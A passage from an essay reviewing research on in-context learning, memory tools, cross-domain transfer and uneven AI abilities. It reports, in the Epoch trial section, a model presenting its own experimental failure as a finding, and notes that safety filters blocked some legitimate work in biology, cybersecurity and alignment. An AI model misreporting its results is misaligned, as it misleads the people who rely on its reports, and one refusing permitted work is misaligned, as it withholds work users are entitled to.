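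In the puzzle, suppose the programmers' code is 99 times as common in the training text as the one that counts every letter, but each example in the prompt is 20 times as probable under the rarer code. The odds on the rarer code start at 1 to 99. They rise to 20 to 99 after one example, about 4 to 1 after two, and about 81 to 1 after three, so a few examples can overturn a strong expectation. However, if a rule started with a probability of zero, no number of examples would help, because zero times 20 is still zero. If this account were complete, and models gave some probability only to the exact tasks in their training, they could never learn anything new from the prompt.

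### New tasks inside and outside a familiar family

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested that strict version using linear regression. In a small case, a hidden rule multiplies two inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. If the inputs 3 and 1 give 5, and 1 and 1 give 1, the fixed numbers must be 2 and −1, so 4 and 2 will give 6. The researchers used eight inputs, up to 16 examples and random noise, and counted each set of eight fixed numbers as one task.

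The researchers trained small networks on different numbers of tasks and compared them with two ideal predictors. One was limited to the training tasks and selected whichever best fitted the examples. The other, ridge regression, could estimate any set of fixed numbers.

With up to about 64 training tasks, a network behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more variety it moved towards the second. The turning point came between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. More practice on the same tasks made the network better at new ones above that point, but more dependent on its training tasks below it. The improvement came with some loss of accuracy on the training tasks, even though the network was trained only for accuracy on those. Variety in training can therefore produce a method that works on tasks the network has never seen, which choosing from a list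 of old tasks can't explain.

All the tasks in this experiment had the same form, though. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested what happens when the form changes. They trained a network on a mixture of straight lines and waves. Given points from a new line or wave, it recognised the family and predicted further points well. Given points from a line and a wave added together, it made erratic predictions unless one of the two dominated. It also failed on waves much faster or slower than those in training.

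The two results are consistent. Each network had learned a general method for its own family of tasks, and the prompt could supply the details of a task but not a method for a different family. This is good evidence about small networks trained only on numbers, but much weaker evidence about language models. GPT-3 had about 18,000 times as many weights as the network that failed on lines plus waves, and its training text covered an enormous number of families of tasks. A current model can also reason in words that the data look like a wave on a slope, then write a program to fit that curve.

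### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written text outside the work of linguists, so language models had probably seen next to none of it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a 500-page grammar of Kalamang and asked them to translate. The models did fairly well, though not as well as a person who had studied the same materials, and they seemed able to learn a language from a textbook.

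In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of the book were helping. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its grammar explanations separately. The table shows how much the model's translations of 100 test sentences overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
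|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the text but accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The whole book was somewhat better than the examples alone for writing Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues found that this was because it contained more of the words in the test. A small translation model they trained on the book's example sentences wrote Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the whole book.

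This undermines the idea that the model studied grammar as a student would. The model may still have learned from the prompt, since the example sentences were there too, and children also learn their first language without reading explanations of it. But a model that already writes fluent English can do much of the task by looking up words and arranging them sensibly, and that is a much smaller achievement than learning a language.

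### Tests of newer models

Later models can follow a grammar without any examples. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) tested models on pairs of invented languages, with rules for translating one into the other. A rule might give the translation of a word or move a verb from before its object to after it. The prompt contained only the rules and a sentence to translate, and a translation counted only if it was exactly right.

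GPT-5 translated short sentences almost perfectly when the grammars were small, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, roughly what a human language would need. Changing the word order made little difference, so rearranging sentences was not the main difficulty. The model more often picked the wrong word from the vocabulary or left a word untranslated.

One result does suggest that performance depends on training. When the target language was written in Hebrew letters with vowel marks, GPT-5 got nothing right, even with small grammars. The underlying rules had not changed, only the writing system. Petty and colleagues suspect that models have trouble producing character sequences unlike those in their training data, even when the prompt contains everything they need.

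Real languages are harder than these tidy grammars. In *Rashid*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten real languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, by swapping letters according to a fixed code. They gave GPT-5.1 dictionary entries, three translated examples and notes on grammar. These helped it to understand the disguised languages but hardly helped it to write them. The test used whole paragraphs, and a single critical error was enough for the worst possible score. About 12% of the model's translations into English avoided that score, compared with 1% of its translations into the disguised languages. A person with the same few materials would probably also write badly, so this is better evidence of how much there is to learn in a language than of a special weakness in the model.

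The broadest test, *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers much more than translation. Experts wrote or collected 500 sets of documents that models were unlikely to have seen, including the legal system of a fictional country, new programming languages and manuals for unfamiliar products. They set 1,899 tasks that depended on this material. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the documents, ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

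The first comparison matters more for whether models can learn from a prompt. The rise from below 1% to 23.7% means that GPT-5.1 was using knowledge it had just read. The low final score shows that it did so unreliably, although the marking was strict. Tasks had an average of 16.6 requirements, and missing any one of them meant failing the task. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement would complete about a quarter of such tasks.

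In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro detected that the command was not in the manual, but the safe alternative it wrote left out the airspace request that the manual required. Such failures are common. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied it in 62%, and many answers did both. GPT-5.1 also did worse on tasks that required it to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulation, solving 18.1% of them.

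These scores come from models released in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's success at discovering the rules of new games suggests that models have since improved at discovery. Developers can also train for the skill directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts with dictionary entries, example sentences and sometimes grammar notes, and rewarded them for good translations. On five languages that were not part of this training, one model's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. Training the same model to reproduce correct translations lowered its score on those languages to 0.09, although it improved on the languages it had practised. Rewarding good translations seems to have taught the model how to use a dictionary and examples, while training it to reproduce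 correct translations taught it particular languages.

I think learning from a prompt can fall between acquiring an entirely new skill and selecting an old one, because old skills can be combined in a new way. Someone who solves the puzzle about "candle" already knows how to count letters and find the first and last ones. Only the combination is new, but we would still say that they learned a rule. Current models can clearly learn in this sense, but they become less reliable as the number of new rules grows or when the component skills are unfamiliar.

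### What remains when the prompt is gone

A model's weights stay fixed while it learns from the prompt, so it loses what it learned when the text is removed, unless something outside the weights has kept a record.

The simplest remedy is to keep the whole transcript and include it in the next prompt. This becomes expensive, and eventually the text no longer fits, so memory tools keep less. Some let the model write notes, and others store individual facts and retrieve those that seem relevant. *From Context to Skills* (2026) proposes condensing what a model learns from a set of documents into a short text file of skills, which goes at the start of later prompts. People can read and correct such a file, but it can hold only what the model can put into words.

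*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such methods help a system improve over a series of related jobs. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. A system that remembers this needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

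The researchers ran each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh for every job. They then calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. This measure doesn't credit a strong model for what it could already do. The table gives average gains over six series of jobs.

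| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Transcript, condensed as it grows (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Whole transcript | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Retrieved facts (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A "playbook" of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
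| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Mem0 did as well as the plain transcript with the same model, so Asawa and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that plain transcripts beat dedicated memory systems. On the online leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which covers the same 12 systems, Mem0 is ahead of the transcript, at 22.4% to 18.9%, and GPT-5.4 with notes has a gain of 15.6%. The order of the memory methods is therefore uncertain. In both sets of results, however, every system captured only about a quarter or less of the improvement available to it.

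The systems often reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback, or continued to use outdated facts. Results varied greatly between jobs. Claude Code had a gain of 65.1% at forecasting furniture sales, while no system learned much from a series of medical studies with misleading correlations. The longest series had 120 jobs, so the benchmark does not cover the months over which an employee gains experience.

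The other approach is to change the weights. A system could train briefly on the record of each job, so that the lesson no longer took up space in the prompt. Researchers have developed several methods for this, but Asawa and colleagues did not test any of them. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the weights for a new task damages the ability to do old ones. There is also a problem for companies whose customers all share one model, because a lesson from one customer may be wrong for the others or may be confidential.

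If *no general machine* means that a model can do only what its training prepared it to do, these experiments count against it. A simple switchboard would have no program for the laws of a newly invented country, yet GPT-5.1 could sometimes apply such laws after reading them once. The experiments do not rule out the narrower claim that no machine yet builds up skill over months of varied work as people do. Memory tools have made some progress on that problem but have not solved it.

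## Whether training in one domain improves others

One way to test the switchboard objection is to train a model on one kind of material and measure whether its performance on another kind changes. An improvement is called positive transfer, and a decline is called negative transfer. If the model were a bundle of entirely separate skills, training on one kind of material would cause neither.

Such experiments reveal more about how a model works than correlated scores do. Positive transfer is more informative than negative transfer, which may show only that two skills, even unrelated ones, compete for the same weights.

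### Designing a fair comparison

To test properly whether code improves reasoning, researchers need to train models of the same size on the same number of tokens and change only the mix of data. Comparing existing models that did and did not train on code is the easiest method, but those models usually differ in size, amount of training and much else.

Even this design needs careful interpretation, because every token of code replaces a token of text. If the model with code does worse on history questions, it may simply have been trained on less history. A tie would be impressive, because it would mean the code was as useful as the text it replaced.

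For this reason Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, ran two versions of the experiment. In the "competitive" version, every model trained on 132 billion tokens in total, so a half-code model trained on only 66 billion tokens of text. In the "additive" version, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of text, and the half-code model also trained on 132 billion tokens of code. They compared this half-code model with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text alone, so extra training could not explain a gain.

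### Early experiments with many tasks

Researchers tried training models on a mix of language tasks before they studied code closely. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, which treats every task as turning one piece of text into another, so a single network could train on summarising, question answering and classification without changes to its design.

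*ExT5* (2021) added a large collection of such tasks to the first stage of training. The resulting model beat T5 on six of the nine tasks in the GEM benchmark and roughly tied on the other three. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, the largest version averaged 89.4 to T5's 88.7 but did worse than T5 on four of the eight.

### Does code improve other skills?

By the early 2020s, many developers believed that training on computer code improved reasoning about subjects unrelated to programming. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, compared two models with 2.6 billion weights, one trained on text and Python programs and the other on text alone. The model trained on both did better on all four tests of general reasoning. It scored 36.1% on analogies, compared with 32.2% for the text-only model, 40.9% on logic, compared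 with 36.4%, and 28.7% on Chinese legal exam questions, compared with 27.0%. The difference on science was very small.

These gains are weak evidence. The logic scores are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the test had only 22 questions and that the improvement was a single correct answer. Petty and colleagues also point out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the other on only about 26.5 billion. When Ma and colleagues instead added code at the later stage, when a model learns to follow instructions, the model's scores on science and analogies fell by one or two points.

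In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all. The model with 25% code scored 3.4% higher than the text-only model on reasoning in ordinary language. This is a relative change, so it would turn a score of 50 into 51.7. Scores on factual questions fell by 3.4% with 25% code and by 31% with 75%.

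The paper's headline figure, an 8.2% gain in reasoning, comes from a different model, which was trained first on equal amounts of code and text and then mostly on text. It also did about 4% better than the text-only model on factual questions. Training on code can therefore improve a model's reasoning without reducing its factual knowledge, at least if it is trained on enough text afterwards.

Petty and colleagues used models with 374 million weights and repeated each run from five random starting points. More code helped with arithmetic and with translating English sentences into logical formulas. In one version of the formula task, the harder sentences used familiar phrases in new positions. The researchers estimated from a fitted line that accuracy on these sentences rose by about 15 percentage points between no code and all code. Code made the models worse at turning active sentences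 into passive ones, working out what a speaker implied, finding the shared root of several words, and answering general knowledge questions. These declines also appeared in the additive version, where every model was trained on the same amount of non-code text, so a loss of that text cannot fully explain them.

Across the multiple-choice tasks in BigBench, a large benchmark, training on code produced clear gains on some tasks and made the effects more varied. In the competitive version, it did not significantly change the average. We would expect this if code shares something with particular skills rather than raising a general ability.

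A much larger experiment casts doubt on whether training on code improves mathematics. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models on a 10-trillion-token collection, with and without pure code. The models trained with code were far better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average. Scores on school arithmetic hardly changed, while scores on olympiad problems fell by 47%.

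When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, they replaced it with more of all the other data, including mathematics. If code had made up a fifth of the data, the model without it would have trained on a quarter more mathematics. The result therefore shows that code is a poor substitute for other data for solving hard mathematical problems, not that training on code damages mathematical ability. The reverse experiment also had mixed results. Mathematical data raised scores on competitive programming by up to 37% but lowered scores on a test of code reasoning by 17%.

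The disagreement with earlier studies may come from how each study defined code. Zhao and colleagues kept notebooks, forum answers and other mixtures of programs and explanation in both versions of their data, and removed only standalone programs. Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup such as HTML and Markdown as code, and web pages in those formats contain a lot of ordinary writing. Some of the apparent benefit of code may therefore have come from the prose mixed in with it.

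### Why code might help

Ma and colleagues suggested that code is more logical and less ambiguous than ordinary writing. A working program must have its steps in the right order, so learning to predict programs might teach a model to reason in steps. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments to test which features of code matter, training models on code they had damaged in various ways. Edits to layout and syntax usually did more harm than changes to names and comments, especially in mathematics. Pseudocode, which keeps a program's structure but drops the strict grammar of a programming language, often worked as well as real code. Numbered instructions in plain English generally worked worst.

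This supports the idea that structure matters. But models trained on code with deliberately misleading comments also did well, and Waheed and colleagues suspect that these models were exploiting surface regularities. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) found that reasoning improved most with training on moderately complex programs, rather than the most complex ones, and that some kinds of code gave no benefit.

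Another explanation is that code is cleaner than the average web page. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the web code in a code-only training set with programming problems that had formally verified solutions. Reasoning in ordinary language improved by 9%, although the amount of code was the same. If the benefit comes from quality, transfer from code is weaker evidence of shared skills, since carefully written prose might help just as much.

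Code might also teach models to keep track of changes. If a program sets *x* to 3, adds 2 and later prints *x*, predicting the output requires following the value of *x*. A reader does something similar when a character in a story moves a key from a drawer to a pocket. Petty and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and others, which found that models trained on code were better at this kind of tracking. But the study compared existing models, so other differences between them could explain the result.

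These explanations are compatible, and each predicts help with some tasks and not others. Learning to track variables, for example, would not improve general knowledge. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that a larger share of code in the training data was associated with better scores on science and social reasoning but worse scores on physical reasoning. The worse scores may be due to code containing few descriptions of physical objects.

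### Rewarding a model for mathematics

Mathematics is a popular subject for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that many had improved only at mathematics. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while the other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

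| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
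| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two copies were almost equally good at competition mathematics, but the one trained by imitation got worse at several other skills, while the one trained with rewards improved at every one in the table. A likely reason is that rewards strengthen solutions the model can already produce, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues found that training with rewards changed the model's internal activity and word choice much less than imitation did.

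The paper summarises transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The result for other kinds of reasoning was about 80%, but most of that comes from a planning test on which the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the figure would be about 15%.

Other experiments suggest that the subject of training sometimes matters little. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 mathematics problems. Its score on the programming exercises in HumanEval rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the mathematics problems included almost no programming. A second copy, trained only on everyday chat requests with a reward model scoring the replies, reached 82.3% on HumanEval. It scored 79.2% on competition mathematics, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics.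 But chat training improved conversation far more than mathematics training did.

A few thousand chat requests cannot have taught the model much algebra. Yin and colleagues also found that most of the gains in mathematics and programming had appeared after only 1,000 requests. Reward probably helped the model use what it had already learned in pretraining.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used Qwen3-4B-Base in *When Domains Interact*, and tested every combination of four subjects. The logic problems involved working out who is lying and who is telling the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 other types. The table shows gains in percentage points.

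| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model got better at mathematics whichever domain it was trained on, but it got much better at logic or puzzles only when it was trained on that same domain. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had read a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so reinforcement learning in any domain could bring out what it had learned, but that it had seen few puzzles of these kinds.

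Much of the transfer in the first two columns could simply be the model learning to finish an answer in the expected form, since its starting scores were so low. It began at about 40% in mathematics, yet Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same untrained model on the same 500 problems. In science it began at about 10%, and practice in mathematics raised that only to 19.6%. Both science scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

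The effect is smaller in studies with better controls. Yin and colleagues sorted the mistakes on the 500 mathematics problems and found that training on chat cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, while formatting errors were rare throughout. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model that already formatted its answers correctly learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. Reinforcement learning raised its score on school arithmetic problems from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone gave no improvement. Both results look like real transfer, but between fairly similar tasks.

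Newer and stronger models seem to gain less from training in another domain. *ROSS* (2026) gave a model with 35 billion weights further training in mathematics, and its scores on two programming tests and one instruction-following test rose by 1.3 to 3.9 points. Training in programming raised its average mathematics score by less than one point. Whether the effect is a gain or a loss also varies between studies. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which training on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but made programming 3.23% worse. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on one subject improved results on a different one in nine of twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped every other subject, but training on writing database queries did not help mathematics.

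The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% on science after training on science alone. The score was 40.8% when mathematics training came first and 25.4% when it came afterwards.

### Transfer between languages

Multilingual models allow a cleaner measurement because researchers can do the same test in every language. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, first recorded how well a model predicted text in one language after *d* tokens of that language. They then found how many tokens, *b*, a model trained equally on two languages needed to do as well in the first. The transfer score is

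(2*d* − *b*) / *d*.

Suppose *d* is 42 billion. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, it has trained on the same 42 billion in the first language, so the second language neither helped nor hurt and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the second language interfered with learning the first.

One study measured transfer directly for 80 language pairs and estimated it for the remaining pairs among 38 languages. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. But the average pair interfered, scoring −0.23 on a normalised scale when the languages shared a script and −0.39 when they did not. Transfer was often one-way, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return.

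Sharing a script made more difference than belonging to the same language family. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from shared word fragments, which is a shallower kind of transfer than learning grammar or reasoning once and using it in both languages.

Models seem to need less text per language when they are trained on more languages. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep performance the same with 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text, or 32% less text per language. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a measure of total transfer from the other languages in a mix closely predicted how well models learned English, French, German and Korean.

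### Ruling out shared content

Two domains can seem to share a skill when they only share content. A program that calculates income tax contains tax rates, so a model trained on it may answer tax questions better without reasoning any better. Shared formatting can have the same effect. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) explains that code is full of brackets, colons and short names in quotation marks, which also make up most of a request to use a tool. A model trained on code may be good at such requests mainly because it has learned to produce the punctuation.

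Removing copies of the test questions from the training data is necessary but not sufficient, because related facts remain. Zhao and colleagues went further by separating programs from the explanations around them. Another precaution is to keep later stages of training separate from the data under study. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) sensibly holds 70% of its training data fixed and varies the rest, but one of the varied sources also supplies the examples for a later stage, so a gain from that source may just be extra practice.

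Researchers can also check whether a model has only become better at producing well-formed output. Petty and colleagues suspected that training on code had helped with logical formulas by teaching models to close their brackets. They counted balanced brackets and found that code had hardly changed the number, so the models had become better at working out which word played which role. Artificial data are the strictest control, because an invented language contains no facts about the world and any benefit must come from its patterns. Petty and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on invented formal languages helped models to combine familiar words in new ways.

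No control of this kind is complete for reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues could keep programming out of the 5,000 mathematics problems, but the model's pretraining had already included a lot of code. Their result shows that practice in one subject can improve how a model uses its knowledge of another, not that a model that has never seen code can learn programming from mathematics.

### How much the skills share

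The experiments rule out the idea that a language model is a switchboard connecting programs that have nothing in common. Training on conversation reduced reasoning errors in mathematics, and training on code improved the handling of logical formulas for reasons other than neater output. Training on mathematics can also harm performance in science, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because it would not affect a separate science program.

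A defender of the switchboard view could add one shared component that makes every program work step by step and finish its answers. Training on almost any subject would then quickly improve many others, but further improvement in each would require practice in that subject. This fits the results of reinforcement learning fairly well. It fits less well with the effects of code in pretraining, which helped some skills and harmed others, as if certain skills shared certain parts.

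Nearly all the controlled experiments used models far smaller than GPT-6 Astra, so nobody outside the companies knows how much machinery its skills share. In the tested models, transfer refutes the strong version of *no general machine*, in which a language model is only a package of unconnected narrow skills. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which the skills share some machinery but most still have to be learned separately.

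## Uneven ability across tasks

Language models are much better at some skills than at others, as a model probably would be if it had to learn most of its skills separately. GPT-6 Astra helped prove new results about prime numbers, but in a trial at Epoch AI it mistook an error in its own experiment for a discovery. Researchers say a model has a jagged profile when its ability is far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. Sceptics see jagged profiles as a sign that language models have many special abilities rather than general intelligence.

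### An experiment with consultants

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues about an experiment on people who used AI. The word describes their finding that AI help improves people's work on some tasks and worsens it on others that seem about as difficult. The paper first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026).

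In the experiment, researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One exercise was to invent a product and plan its launch, in 18 small tasks. The other was a business case that the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, by making the right answer depend on comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes.

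A later summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports that on the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

The researchers picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the result shows that such gaps existed but not how common they were. It also measures people with AI rather than the AI alone. Most consultants could solve the case by themselves, so many of those who failed with GPT-4 had probably trusted a wrong answer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if users can't tell where it will fail.

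GPT-4 is now long out of date, and most writers use "jagged" for the abilities of the model itself.

### Measuring a jagged profile

Raw percentages are a poor measure of unevenness because some tests are harder than others. The usual solution is to compare the model with people, as in this invented example.

| Test | Model | Typical adult | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs | 90 | 98 | 98 |
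| Tax law | 60 | 5 | 85 |

Whether the model's abilities look uneven depends heavily on which people we compare it with. The model scores a higher percentage on photographs than on tax law. Compared with a typical adult, however, it is 8 points behind on photographs and 55 points ahead on tax law, which is a jagged profile. Compared with specialists, it is behind on both tests, so it looks weaker rather than jagged.

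The model's unevenness also depends on using people as the standard. If the model were the standard, the typical adult would be 8 points ahead on photographs and 55 behind on tax law, which is exactly as uneven as the model was when compared with people.

Chance can also make a system's abilities look uneven. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task. If a system had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly and took ten tests of 20 questions each, its best and worst scores would typically be about 34 percentage points apart, even though it was equally able on all ten. With 2,000 questions per test, the difference would be only about 3 points.

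*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities of several AI systems from their performance on tasks that require those abilities. The systems had largely the same strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall ability. Language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) were among their strongest abilities. Planning actions and object permanence were among their weakest. Object permanence is the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, which babies develop in their first year or so.

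A strong general factor can coexist with uneven ability across tasks, partly because models tend to be strong and weak at the same tasks. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a language test and 50, 40 and 30 on a planning test. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, even though every model scores 40 points lower on planning.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure of this unevenness. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) reports that it has appeared between tasks and with changes in a model's size, its computing budget, and the complexity and specification of a problem. The paper describes systematic study of the subject as being at an early stage.

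### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a trial of six models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The 11 tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It attempted each task once, without human help.

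*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. The models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the 65% doesn't show that they were two thirds of the way to doing the job.

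The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement. Astra, for example, ran a small pilot experiment on other language models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still made a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

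Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could now do it acceptably in one try most of the time. Removing tasks once models succeed at them is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but it biases the average against the models. The November round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong again found that no model met the standard for an employee.

### Freelance projects

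The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and Scale Labs built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

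The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out, or 6 of 240 projects. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, up to 24 hours, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the weights alone may not account for the whole rise. But Fable 5 is older than the models Epoch tested in the autumn, which would probably score higher.

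One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed.

Models did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. The time a person needs is therefore a poor predictor of model performance across such varied work, though a fairly good one within programming.

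The index compares each model with a different professional on each project, so the low rate does not show how a model compares with any one person. Few jewellery designers could also transcribe music, animate an advertisement and draw a floor plan to a professional standard. A single person who attempted all 240 projects might well score below 15.8%, although nobody has tried.

### Mathematics, software and refusals

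Differences among the leading models are smaller. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as its general index. According to Epoch AI, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with an overall score of 160.

Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software when it came out. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software, at 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

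This does not show that Astra is nearly as good at software as at mathematics by human standards. The index infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. If every model failed at something children find easy, the index would rate that task as very hard, and failing it would barely lower any model's score. The split can reveal how one model's strengths differ from another's, but not weaknesses they all share.

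Some apparent weaknesses are refusals, which make a model less useful but are not evidence that it lacks the ability. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on 206 very difficult tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%, although they consider Astra bad at software engineering. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did best at biology, probably because its rivals refused more often.

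### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

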